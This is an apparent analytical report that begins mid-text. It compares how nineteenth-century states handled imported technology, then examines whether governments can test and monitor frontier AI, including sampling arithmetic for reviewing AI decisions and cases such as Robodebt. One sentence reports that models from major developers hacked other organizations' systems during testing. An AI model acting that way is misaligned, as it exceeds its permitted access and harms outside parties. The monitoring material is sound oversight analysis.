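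In China, the Empress Dowager Cixi did not allow railway development until 1889, and the scholar Feng Guifen doubted that farm machinery would help a country with so many farmers. In Japan, by contrast, the new emperor's oath of 1868 promised to seek knowledge throughout the world.

Haym and Motin reject two simpler explanations. If resources had determined the outcome, China should have done better. If danger had, China, with British, French and Russian territory on its borders, should have been more eager to reform than an island state. The second argument counts against the idea that danger always produces reform, but not against Koyama and colleagues' model, in which danger from several sides makes central reform too expensive for a large country.

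Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, also give ideas the leading role. They argue that China's imperial ideology could not explain a naval defeat by Japan, so the war of 1894–95 opened the way for China to borrow Japan's reforms. A related paper by Ma, Rubin and Yin, *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, puts more weight on political centralization and the kinds of knowledge each country acquired. It separates propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to make things. Its account is closer to the codification study's explanation of Japan's industrial growth.

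The years after 1901 help show whether disbelief or weak capacity had held back Qing reform. By then the court was convinced that reform was necessary. It reorganized the army, replaced the old ministries in 1906 and sent finance officials to supervise the provinces in 1909. If disbelief had been the main obstacle, reform should now have gone much better. Instead, the provincial assemblies that the court had just created helped to overthrow it in 1911–12. Haym and Motin reply that provincial elites still did not support the court. The test is also imperfect because by 1901 the court owed large indemnities to foreign powers.

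Some of the reluctance they describe may also have been good judgement. They report that the court avoided raising the land tax partly because it feared local officials would misuse the money and grow more powerful. Given what Sng and Moriguchi found about magistrates, that fear was reasonable. A ruler who knows he cannot supervise his tax collectors has good reason to leave taxes alone, and an outsider could easily mistake his restraint for conservatism.

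Embeddedness is also hard to measure. Haym and Motin say it shows in leaders' and elites' resistance to new practices, but that resistance is what they want to explain. A country's years of past dominance are an independent measure, but with only two countries, their effect can't be separated from that of size. Belief does seem to explain some of the timing, since a government that had already paid for two battleships could have afforded a railway before 1889.

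### An army that blocked reform

The Ottoman case is harder to explain by complacency, because several sultans saw the need for military reform and attempted it. Kadercan (2014) argues in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation* that their own army stopped them. The Janissaries, the sultan's permanent infantry, dated from the fourteenth century, when the rest of the Ottoman state was still taking shape. The state took Christian boys from their families, converted them to Islam, trained them together and promoted officers from within the corps, which made the soldiers intensely loyal to one another. They were also stationed in the capital, and the throne did not pass automatically to the eldest son, so a sultan needed their support to stay in power.

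In Kadercan's theory, an army can block reform when it has both a strong identity of its own and a hold over the ruler's survival. European kings of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries relied heavily on mercenaries and private contractors, who had neither and competed for contracts by offering new methods.

The Janissaries refused systematic drill and kept other Ottoman units from adopting it. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who had been thinking of reforming the army, and he was murdered. In the 1730s or 1740s Mahmud I wanted to expand a European-style artillery unit from 300 men to 10,000, but Janissary opposition kept it at 300. In the mid-to-late eighteenth century the corps had 400,000 members on its payroll but at most 50,000 active soldiers. Selim III built a separate army on European lines, which had about 25,000 men by 1806–07. In May 1807 Janissary auxiliaries rioted, and Selim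 had to abandon the new army and give up his throne. In 1826 Mahmud II ordered his artillery to destroy the Janissaries' barracks in Istanbul.

The best evidence for this account is Kadercan's observation that the Ottomans found it much easier to reform their navy and import military technology, neither of which threatened the Janissaries. A general lack of money or administrative skill should have slowed those changes too. He also points to Russia, where a similar corps of musketeers, the Streltsy, resisted Peter the Great's plans until he destroyed the corps after a mutiny in 1698. Russia then reformed its army more than a century before the Ottomans did.

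But the veto cannot explain what happened after 1826. If the Janissaries had been the only serious obstacle, the Ottoman state should have caught up once they were gone. It did reform, but it still lost wars and defaulted on its debts. Muhammad Ali had removed the same kind of obstacle in Egypt in 1811, when he massacred the leaders of the Mamluk military caste, and Egypt too lost control of its revenue. Kadercan accepts that a lack of financial, organizational and technological capacity explains the Ottoman failure in the nineteenth century well, but his argument is about why the empire was already so far behind.

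Japan had a privileged warrior class as well. The samurai lost their stipends and their right to wear swords, and many rebelled. But they had served some 260 lords rather than one ruler, and never acted as a single body. The government's conscript army defeated their last large rising, in Satsuma in 1877.

### Ethiopia and Siam

The countries considered so far all helped to suggest the capacity explanation, so they are a weak test of it. Ethiopia and Siam (now Thailand) are better tests.

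On 1 March 1896, near Adwa in northern Ethiopia, the army of Emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian force of about 17,000. Menelik had no modern civil service and did not appoint a cabinet until 1907. He had bought rifles from French dealers and, before the two countries fell out, from Italy. Regional lords brought their own followers, forming an army of perhaps 100,000 men. The Italian commander, under pressure from Rome to produce a victory, sent his brigades forward at night with poor maps. The brigades lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians beat them separately. Twenty years earlier, Ethiopia had also defeated Egypt, which had a more modern army and a much more developed bureaucracy.

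This counts against any version of the explanation in which a state needs a modern bureaucracy to win a war with imported weapons. A defender could answer that gathering and feeding so many men was itself a kind of capacity, and Menelik did collect grain as tax to supply his soldiers. But if every state that wins is called capable, no case can contradict the explanation. Ethiopia ranked well below Egypt on the measures used for the other states, such as cash revenue, written accounts and salaried officials.

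Adwa also contradicts a simple reading of Koyama and colleagues' model, because Ethiopia's lords pooled their forces without first forming a centralized state. China's regional fleets did not combine, even though China had a far more elaborate government.

The type of weapon probably matters most here. A soldier can keep a rifle working for years with cartridges, oil and occasional help from a smith, whereas a battleship needs a dry dock and trained engineers. Menelik also needed to win only once. His army was running out of food and could not have stayed in the field much longer. When Italy invaded again in 1935, with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, it took Addis Ababa in seven months. That defeat fits the capacity explanation, but it also fits almost any other, since Italy was far richer and sent a much larger army than in 1896.

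Siam did much more to build state capacity. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, set up a central revenue office in 1873 and reorganized the government into ministries in 1892. He then sent salaried officials to run provinces that local families had governed. An unequal treaty of 1855 capped Siam's import duties at 3 percent, but his government still greatly increased its revenue. Siam took no foreign loan until 1905 and never became a colony.

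The dates make it difficult to credit the provincial reforms for Siam's continued independence. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way past new British-made guns at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River and anchored at Bangkok. Siam gave up its territory east of the Mekong. In January 1896 Britain and France, which both wanted a buffer between British Burma and French Indochina, each promised not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the centre of Siam, without the other's consent. The reforms had barely begun by then. When they were well advanced, Siam lost more land, to France in 1904 and 1907 and to Britain in 1909.

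Size is not a good explanation either. Siam had fewer people than Korea, which Koyama and colleagues treat as too small to defend itself.

Comparing Siam with Persia helps to separate the effect of being a buffer state from the effect of state capacity. Like Siam, Persia lay between two empires, the Russian and the British, and remained formally independent. But its government was short of money, and in 1900 it pledged most of its customs revenue as security for a Russian loan. Siam's position probably saved its independence, while its better finances helped it avoid the kind of debt commission that Egypt had to accept.

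### Why the evidence is limited

There are more possible explanations than countries to test them on. Japan was a moderately sized island country with heavy taxes, a large class of literate officials, a history of weakness and no united army opposed to reform. Any of these might explain its success, but no other country in the comparison differed from Japan in only one of them, so their effects can't be separated.

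Hindsight affects which facts seem important. If China and Japan had gone to war in late 1885, just after China's new battleships arrived, China might well have won at sea. Historians would then have had reason to praise Li Hongzhang's flexible regional funding and blame Japan's defeat on its hurry to copy the West.

Foreign powers also changed the results directly. European governments limited Muhammad Ali's army in 1841 because it had been winning, not because his state was weak. The cases also affected one another. After 1895 China paid Japan an indemnity that drained the Chinese treasury and helped pay for Japanese arms, so the war widened the gap in state capacity that is supposed to explain its outcome.

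The most serious difficulty is that adopting technology can create state capacity, as Ralston argued. The conscripts who put down the Satsuma rebels in 1877 carried modern rifles, and their victory protected the government's taxes and schools. Any measure of Japan's capacity in 1880 therefore partly reflects the effect of imported weapons. Sng and Moriguchi's figures are valuable because they predate those imports, but they measure the ability to tax rather than the ability to judge a gun or a ship.

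Comparisons within one country avoid several of these problems. China's maritime customs service, which Robert Hart ran from 1863 to 1908, worked under the same dynasty and across the same distances as the rest of the government. It had well-paid staff and central accounts, and collected growing, dependable revenue. This suggests that organization mattered even where geography and the court's beliefs stayed the same. The service is weaker evidence of what the Qing could do alone, because Hart and most of his senior staff were foreigners.

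### How much did capacity explain?

The answer depends on the outcome in question.

| Outcome | How much state capacity explains | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and replacing imported technology | Most of it | How complex the technology was, and whether people could read about it |
| Keeping control of revenue | A large part | Lenders' terms, cotton prices, treaties and foreign armies |
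| Winning wars | Some of it | The enemy, training, command and the type of weapon |
| Staying independent | Little | Rivalry between empires |

The first judgement is the safest, but partly true by definition, since a state that can train engineers and pay for repairs already has much of what "capacity" means. The second rests on better evidence. The Ottoman treasury could not account for its spending, and this directly raised the price of its loans. But Egypt might have kept control longer if cotton prices had stayed high or its creditors had been willing to wait.

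Weak capacity was also a symptom. In China it came partly from distance and the difficulty of supervising officials, and in the Ottoman Empire partly from an army that had blocked reform for two centuries. But weak capacity also did harm itself, as the shortage of money did at Fuzhou, and it was easier to change than a country's size or neighbours. Japan replaced its land tax within five years of the Meiji Restoration, and Siam put most of its provinces under salaried officials within about twenty years.

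## Can governments that use frontier AI test and monitor it themselves?

Auditors' findings suggest that the US government can test and monitor some of its AI, but that it is adopting AI faster than it is staffing the offices that check it. These checks are easier to study than nineteenth-century inspection, at least in the United States, where auditors have counted some of the people who do the work. Historians know much more about nineteenth-century taxes than about inspection. They can estimate what China and Japan collected two hundred years ago, but they have only one American adviser's word that the Beiyang Fleet went to sea with condemned shells.

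### Five tasks

A hypothetical welfare agency wants a frontier model to read housing benefit applications and their supporting documents, then approve or refuse each claim. Overseeing the model involves five tasks, which require different people, access and powers.

| Task | Staff | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the use | Officials who know the benefit rules, and engineers who know where models go wrong | Past claims, including difficult ones | To set an error limit and rule out some uses |
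| Test before deployment | Testers and statisticians | The exact version of the model the agency will use, and a secure place to run it | To delay the launch |
| Monitor in use | Caseworkers who review decisions, and analysts who look for patterns | Records of every decision and of what happened afterwards | To demand those records from other offices and the supplier |
| Investigate incidents | Investigators who did not buy or build the system | Full logs, the version of the model then in use, and the supplier's engineers | To require answers |
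| Correct or withdraw | Engineers, and enough caseworkers to take over | The system's settings, and a fallback | To switch it off when its users object |

GAO, the US government's audit office, has a framework for federal agencies that runs from the design of an AI system to continuous monitoring. An agency that does the early tasks badly will struggle with the later ones. If it asks only for an "accurate" model, for example, its testers have no grounds for rejecting the one it receives. A more useful specification might allow no more than 2 wrong decisions in 1,000 and require the model to pass any claim involving irregular income to a caseworker.

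To test the model, the agency can run it on old claims whose correct outcome it already knows. Suppose it gets 1,500 randomly chosen claims right without a mistake. A model that was wrong 2 times in 1,000 would manage this only about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.002)^1,500 ≈ 0.05

The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the model meets the limit on claims like these. But caseworkers first have to establish the correct outcome of all 1,500, and the result holds only for that version of the model. If the supplier replaces it, the agency has to test again, and it may not learn of the change unless its contract requires the supplier to tell it.

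The tests themselves can be dangerous. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points to disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organizations' systems while their developers were testing them. Taylor set up the US government's testing centre for AI and now runs an AI company. He argues that AI's capabilities are growing rapidly, and faster than the capacity to check them, and he wants public, standardized testing tools.

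The agency has to keep monitoring the model after launch because the claims will change. A new form or a sudden rise in rents could produce cases unlike any in the test. The agency cannot rely on complaints to find mistakes, because people who are wrongly refused may appeal, but those who are wrongly paid seldom complain.

When something goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the model read and produced, which they can do only if the agency was already keeping records. Agencies also need to prepare for withdrawing a model. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can still legally switch the model off, but it would have nobody to decide claims.

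### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose the model decides 10,000 claims a day, and a caseworker needs five minutes to check each decision. Checking all of them would take:

10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours

If each caseworker can review for seven hours a day, the agency needs about 119 caseworkers, before allowing for holidays and illness. Full review may still be worth the money. If a caseworker takes an hour to decide a claim from scratch, using the model and reviewing all its decisions saves more than nine-tenths of the work. But an agency that bought the model to cut staff is unlikely to keep 119 people to check it.

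It could instead check a random 5 percent. That is 500 decisions, which take about 42 hours, or six caseworkers. Now suppose that 20 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong. The average number of wrong decisions in the sample is:

20 × 0.05 = 1

The other 19 go through. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is about:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

So on more than a third of days, the reviewers would find nothing wrong, even if they recognized every mistake in front of them.

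Over a five-day week they would find about five mistakes. Random sampling like this gives the agency a rough idea of how often the model errs, but it does little for the people whose claims the model gets wrong.

The review is also slow to reveal a change. If an update doubled the errors to 40 a day, the reviewers would find about ten in a week instead of five. They would find ten or more by chance in roughly one ordinary week out of 35, so they might reasonably want another week's figures before reporting a problem. In those two weeks the model would make 400 wrong decisions.

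The agency can find errors more efficiently if it knows where the model tends to make them. Suppose half of the errors occur among the 1,000 claims a day from self-employed people. Checking all 1,000 would take about 83 hours and find ten errors a day, which is ten times as many as the random sample finds, for twice the work. However, the agency would have to learn about this weakness from its tests or earlier reviews, and it would still need to check a random sample of the other claims in case new errors appeared there.

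### Can an agency do without constant review?

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

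Rojas wanted each AI agent to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", so that it could reach only what its job required. He would let agents run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal network and the outside world. His department follows zero-trust principles, under which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside the network, and he said this allowed continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. He also thought suppliers needed to improve their products and the country needed some regulation of AI.

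These safeguards suit his own job, which is protecting computer systems. An agent that cannot open the payroll database cannot leak it, even if no one is watching. The safeguards would help the welfare agency much less, because its model needs permission to refuse claims, and someone monitoring the network cannot tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. The agency would still need people to read some of the decisions, even if it also used a second AI model to check the first.

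Other officials at the same event were more cautious or had found ways to limit the work. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models, so that it can trust their output, and monitors them continuously. The Library of Congress gives each AI experiment a lot of support, so it often receives more proposals than it can take on. The last two agencies are at least partly fitting their use of AI to the staff they have.

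### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The Defense Department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". It chose this approach partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that soldiers will hesitate less to use a system they trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how well the department has put the approach into practice.

As of February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials told the auditors the real total was probably higher. The Responsible AI Division, which leads the work, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. A 2023 memo had authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of the audit. Officials thought they were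 unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department was restructuring its AI office.

A council that is supposed to coordinate Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council resumed meeting, but it still had no charter defining its purpose or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In April 2026 the department had yet to finish 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

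The division writes guidance and provides tools, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work of applying them, so the three people do not oversee the 378 systems alone. GAO therefore also surveyed ten of these organizations between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But only seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks, and four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

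Some obstacles involved access. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Filling the seven vacant posts would not by itself solve either problem.

GAO cautions that ten hand-picked uses cannot represent the whole department. The survey also relied on officials' own accounts of what they had done or planned to do, so a "yes" on monitoring does not show that anyone is checking the outputs. The unfavourable answers are the most informative, because officials had little reason to invent gaps in their own oversight.

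GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations. GAO has not set a date for either. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, some of which concern the workforce.

Meanwhile, the department had made speed a higher priority. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force and said that Responsible AI meant using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. The department's AI office had also lost seniority. It used to report to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command, but in August 2025 it was moved one step further from the top, under the research and engineering chief, whose main job is to develop new technology.

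### Cutting the weapons testers

The Defense Department also has an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, that oversees the testing of weapons, with or without AI, in realistic conditions. The military services run most of the tests, and the office guides them, assesses the results and reports to Congress. It has done this for more than forty years, so its history is a useful indication of how the department treats people whose job is to find faults in what it buys.

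In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had filled 106 of those 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

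GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) finds that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The officers who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. They also worried that the services could avoid some of the tests by using a faster route for buying weapons.

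These officers had reason to oppose cuts to their own office, and the audit came too soon to show whether more faulty weapons would get through. The effect on the office's test data was more concrete. An outside research organization, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data, and when work on its contract stopped, the disruption lasted about two months. The government's testers had themselves come to depend on a supplier, and GAO asked whether the department should build its own store of test data.

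The office has since recovered a little. It had 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, and in June it was reviewing its workload after questions from Congress.

### A federal centre for testing models

A small centre in the Commerce Department, not either of the Pentagon offices, tests new frontier models for the government as a whole. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

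An Associated Press report of November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), describes the centre as tiny. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. At $250,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The US centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director.

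The centre's relationship with AI companies began under President Biden, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, but the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

It has also become less clear who the centre answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior centre officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national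 cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months before.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since an office with the president's attention may more easily get a company to fix a model but have more trouble publishing results that embarrass the administration.

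By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide, on which the centre asked for public comments on 24 November. "Uplift" is how much access to an AI system improves what people can do. Such a guide may help others run better tests, but a ministry choosing between two models would also want to know how each performed.

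When governments don't publish their test results, outsiders have to rely more on the companies. The US centre has assessed models itself, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies choose. But that claim becomes more accurate the longer the centre's assessments stay private.

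Even a much larger centre could do only part of the testing the government needs. It might establish that a model will not help someone build a weapon, but the welfare agency would have to use its own claims and caseworkers to find out how often the same model misreads a housing claim.

Some agencies find it hard to hire people who could test and monitor frontier AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs increased its number of AI uses between 2023 and 2024, but told the Government Accountability Office that it had difficulty recruiting and training AI staff and finding enough technical resources and money.

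### Evidence from 135 countries

Most governments have released nothing comparable to what auditors in the United States publish. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest international evidence. Researchers in each region looked for laws, policies, institutions and evidence of action in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. They scored each country out of 100 and took points off if they found credible evidence that its government was using AI in ways that posed an unacceptable risk.

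About 126 of the 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35. The researchers found evidence that countries were carrying out 55 percent of the policies they had in force, and 45 percent in the poorer countries of the Global South. While 106 countries had active measures on AI literacy, only 28 had independent oversight bodies. Fewer than one in five countries required public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they used.

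The score is a poor measure of technical oversight capacity. It also covers workers' rights, gender and the environment, among other things, so a country could raise it without hiring anyone who can test a model. The index does not assess individual AI systems, and it can miss secret government work, such as testing by an intelligence agency. The figures for oversight bodies and disclosure are more relevant. A government without a list of its AI systems will find it hard to monitor them, although some governments may keep lists they do not publish.

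In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme argues that low scores on implementation do not simply reflect a lack of ambition, because many governments lack money, people who can evaluate AI, and bargaining power with the companies that make it. He also observes that governments usually adopt AI through many separate purchases and software updates, often outside the reach of official policy, rather than through one visible national decision. An oversight office that waits for ministries to announce new AI systems could therefore miss much of what they use.

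### What head counts miss

Staff numbers are the easiest measure of oversight capacity to find, but they can mislead in either direction. An office can look weaker than it is if other people do the same work under different titles. The Defense Department has not fully identified which of its employees count as AI staff, and GAO recommended that it set a timetable for doing so. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. Counts of civilian posts also leave out contractors and military staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, described the weapons testing office's expert contractors as people "you can't just grab off the street."

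The ratio of staff to systems can make an office look stronger than it is. GAO's breakdown of the weapons testing office by branch adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, fewer than the 126 in press reports. The office had 265 weapons programmes on its oversight list in the 2024 fiscal year, or about three for each of those 89 posts. Once the numbers had fallen to 45 posts and 173 programmes, there were just under four programmes per post. The increase was modest partly because a third of the programmes had left the list, which the ratio does not show.

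Staff numbers are also a poor measure of a testing body's authority. A small team whose findings can stop a launch may achieve more than a much larger one whose reports nobody has to answer. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had enough "clout" to get problems fixed, even though it does most of the Air Force's testing. The independent office had more influence because Congress and the press read its annual report.

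Li Hongzhang's refusal to issue substandard rifles is better evidence of oversight than the size of the arsenals that made them. The closest equivalent for government AI would be a record of which systems an agency's testers had delayed, changed or withdrawn, and how long each decision took.

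## What has happened when governments relied on automated systems they could not check?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated rule to unlawfully claim debts from about 433,000 people who had received welfare payments. Its own lawyers had questioned the rule before the scheme began. Two other cases are less clear: the models that banks used to measure their own risks before the 2008 financial crisis, and an American missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026. Lack of oversight did serious harm in Australia and probably contributed to harm in the other two cases, but officials' ignorance of the technology only sometimes explains why oversight was missing.

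### How Robodebt created false debts

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation from before frontier AI. Anyone could have done its central calculation by hand.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain online. If the person did not reply, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. It did the same, without warning, to people who logged on and truthfully confirmed the yearly total.

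Suppose a student earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of a year and lives on benefits, then stops claiming and works for the other 13 at A$1,000 a fortnight. The student reports all of this correctly. The system sees yearly earnings of A$13,000 and calculates:

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Suppose also that people on this benefit may earn A$100 a fortnight freely, then lose 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. The system concludes that the student received too much in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits:

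(A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600

The student owes nothing. With the 10 percent penalty the scheme could add, the false debt comes to A$2,860. An expert who reported to the official inquiry points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff had compared tax and welfare records for years, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, mostly without staff. The government expected the budget package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on removing the people who had done the checking. The department left its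 compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported that by late January 2017, the scheme's online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those it had dealt with. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

### Who warned, and why the warnings failed

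The government received warnings throughout the scheme's life.

| When | Who objected to averaging | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services | Left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services | Kept the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
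| Various dates | Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals | Corrected the individual cases but continued averaging |
| August 2018 | A private law firm, in draft advice | Never asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | Stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the Cabinet proposal said that no change in the law was needed and that the government would keep assessing income the same way.

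The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. The department also falsely explained why its own 2014 advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the debts the system raised were accurate given the available information, and ministers used the report to answer critics for the next two years. The tribunal did not publish its rulings, which made them easier to ignore.

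*Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, March 2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and another had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have asked why the need for a new law had disappeared, but the anti-corruption commission thought he could reasonably rely on his department, since this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget. The anti-corruption commission blamed the 2015 deception partly on a rushed timetable, pressure on staff and their "profound ignorance" of welfare law, and concluded that independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form.

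In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people and later agreed to refund it. It paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. Beach also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

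### Banks' own risk models under Basel II

A bank needs capital, money from its shareholders, to absorb losses on its loans. International rules agreed in 1988 set one minimum for each broad class of loan, such as £4 million of capital for every £100 million of home mortgages. The Basel II rules of 2004 allowed large banks to calculate their own minimums, using models that their national regulator had approved.

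The bank estimated what share of borrowers would default in an average year, and how much it would lose on each defaulted loan. A formula in the rules then estimated the default rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. For mortgages, the bank needed roughly:

capital = share lost on each default × (default rate in the very bad year − average default rate)

Take £100 million of mortgages on which the bank expects to lose 20 percent of each defaulted loan. If it estimates an average default rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 11 percent for the very bad year:

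0.20 × (11.0% − 1.0%) = 2.0%, or £2 million

If it estimates 0.5 percent instead, the formula gives about 6.7 percent:

0.20 × (6.7% − 0.5%) ≈ 1.2%, or £1.2 million

Halving one estimate cuts the capital by almost 40 percent. Records from a few good years cannot show which estimate is right, because few borrowers default in a boom.

A regulator had to judge many such estimates for each bank. Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England wrote in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012) that the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital had grown from single figures to several million. Bank regulators were already close to the position that Engin and colleagues describe, of having formal authority over systems they could not verify.

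In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let five investment banks use similar models under a voluntary programme that began in 2004. The SEC's inspector general examined the programme after one of the banks, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that the SEC had approved four of the five banks before its staff finished inspecting them.

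There is good evidence that some banks used their models to hold less capital. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) studied 115 banks in 21 developed countries and found that they reported less risk per unit of assets once regulators had approved their models. The drop was larger at banks that were short of capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many banks with approved models to oversee. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically understated the risk of their loans under the rules that let them use their own models. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew more about the risk than they told the regulator.

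The evidence that this contributed to the 2008 crisis is weaker. Most European banks began using Basel II only in 2007 or 2008, and American commercial banks had not adopted it when the crisis began. Many of the worst losses came from mortgage securities that credit-rating agencies had misjudged. In Britain, the regulator approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The bank announced a higher dividend in July, and customers queued to withdraw their savings in September. But Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow, and more capital might not have saved it.

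Banks' trading models are more likely to have contributed to the crisis, because regulators had accepted them since the late 1990s. The Swiss bank UBS wrote off more than $18 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. It told shareholders the next year that its risk measures had relied on five years of data from a period of growth. Approved models probably left some trading banks with too little capital, which made the crisis worse, but there is little evidence that they were its main cause.

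Regulators later limited how far a bank could lower its measured risk by using its own models. Under rules agreed in 2017, the modeled figure cannot be less than 72.5 percent of the figure a standard method gives.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 120 children.

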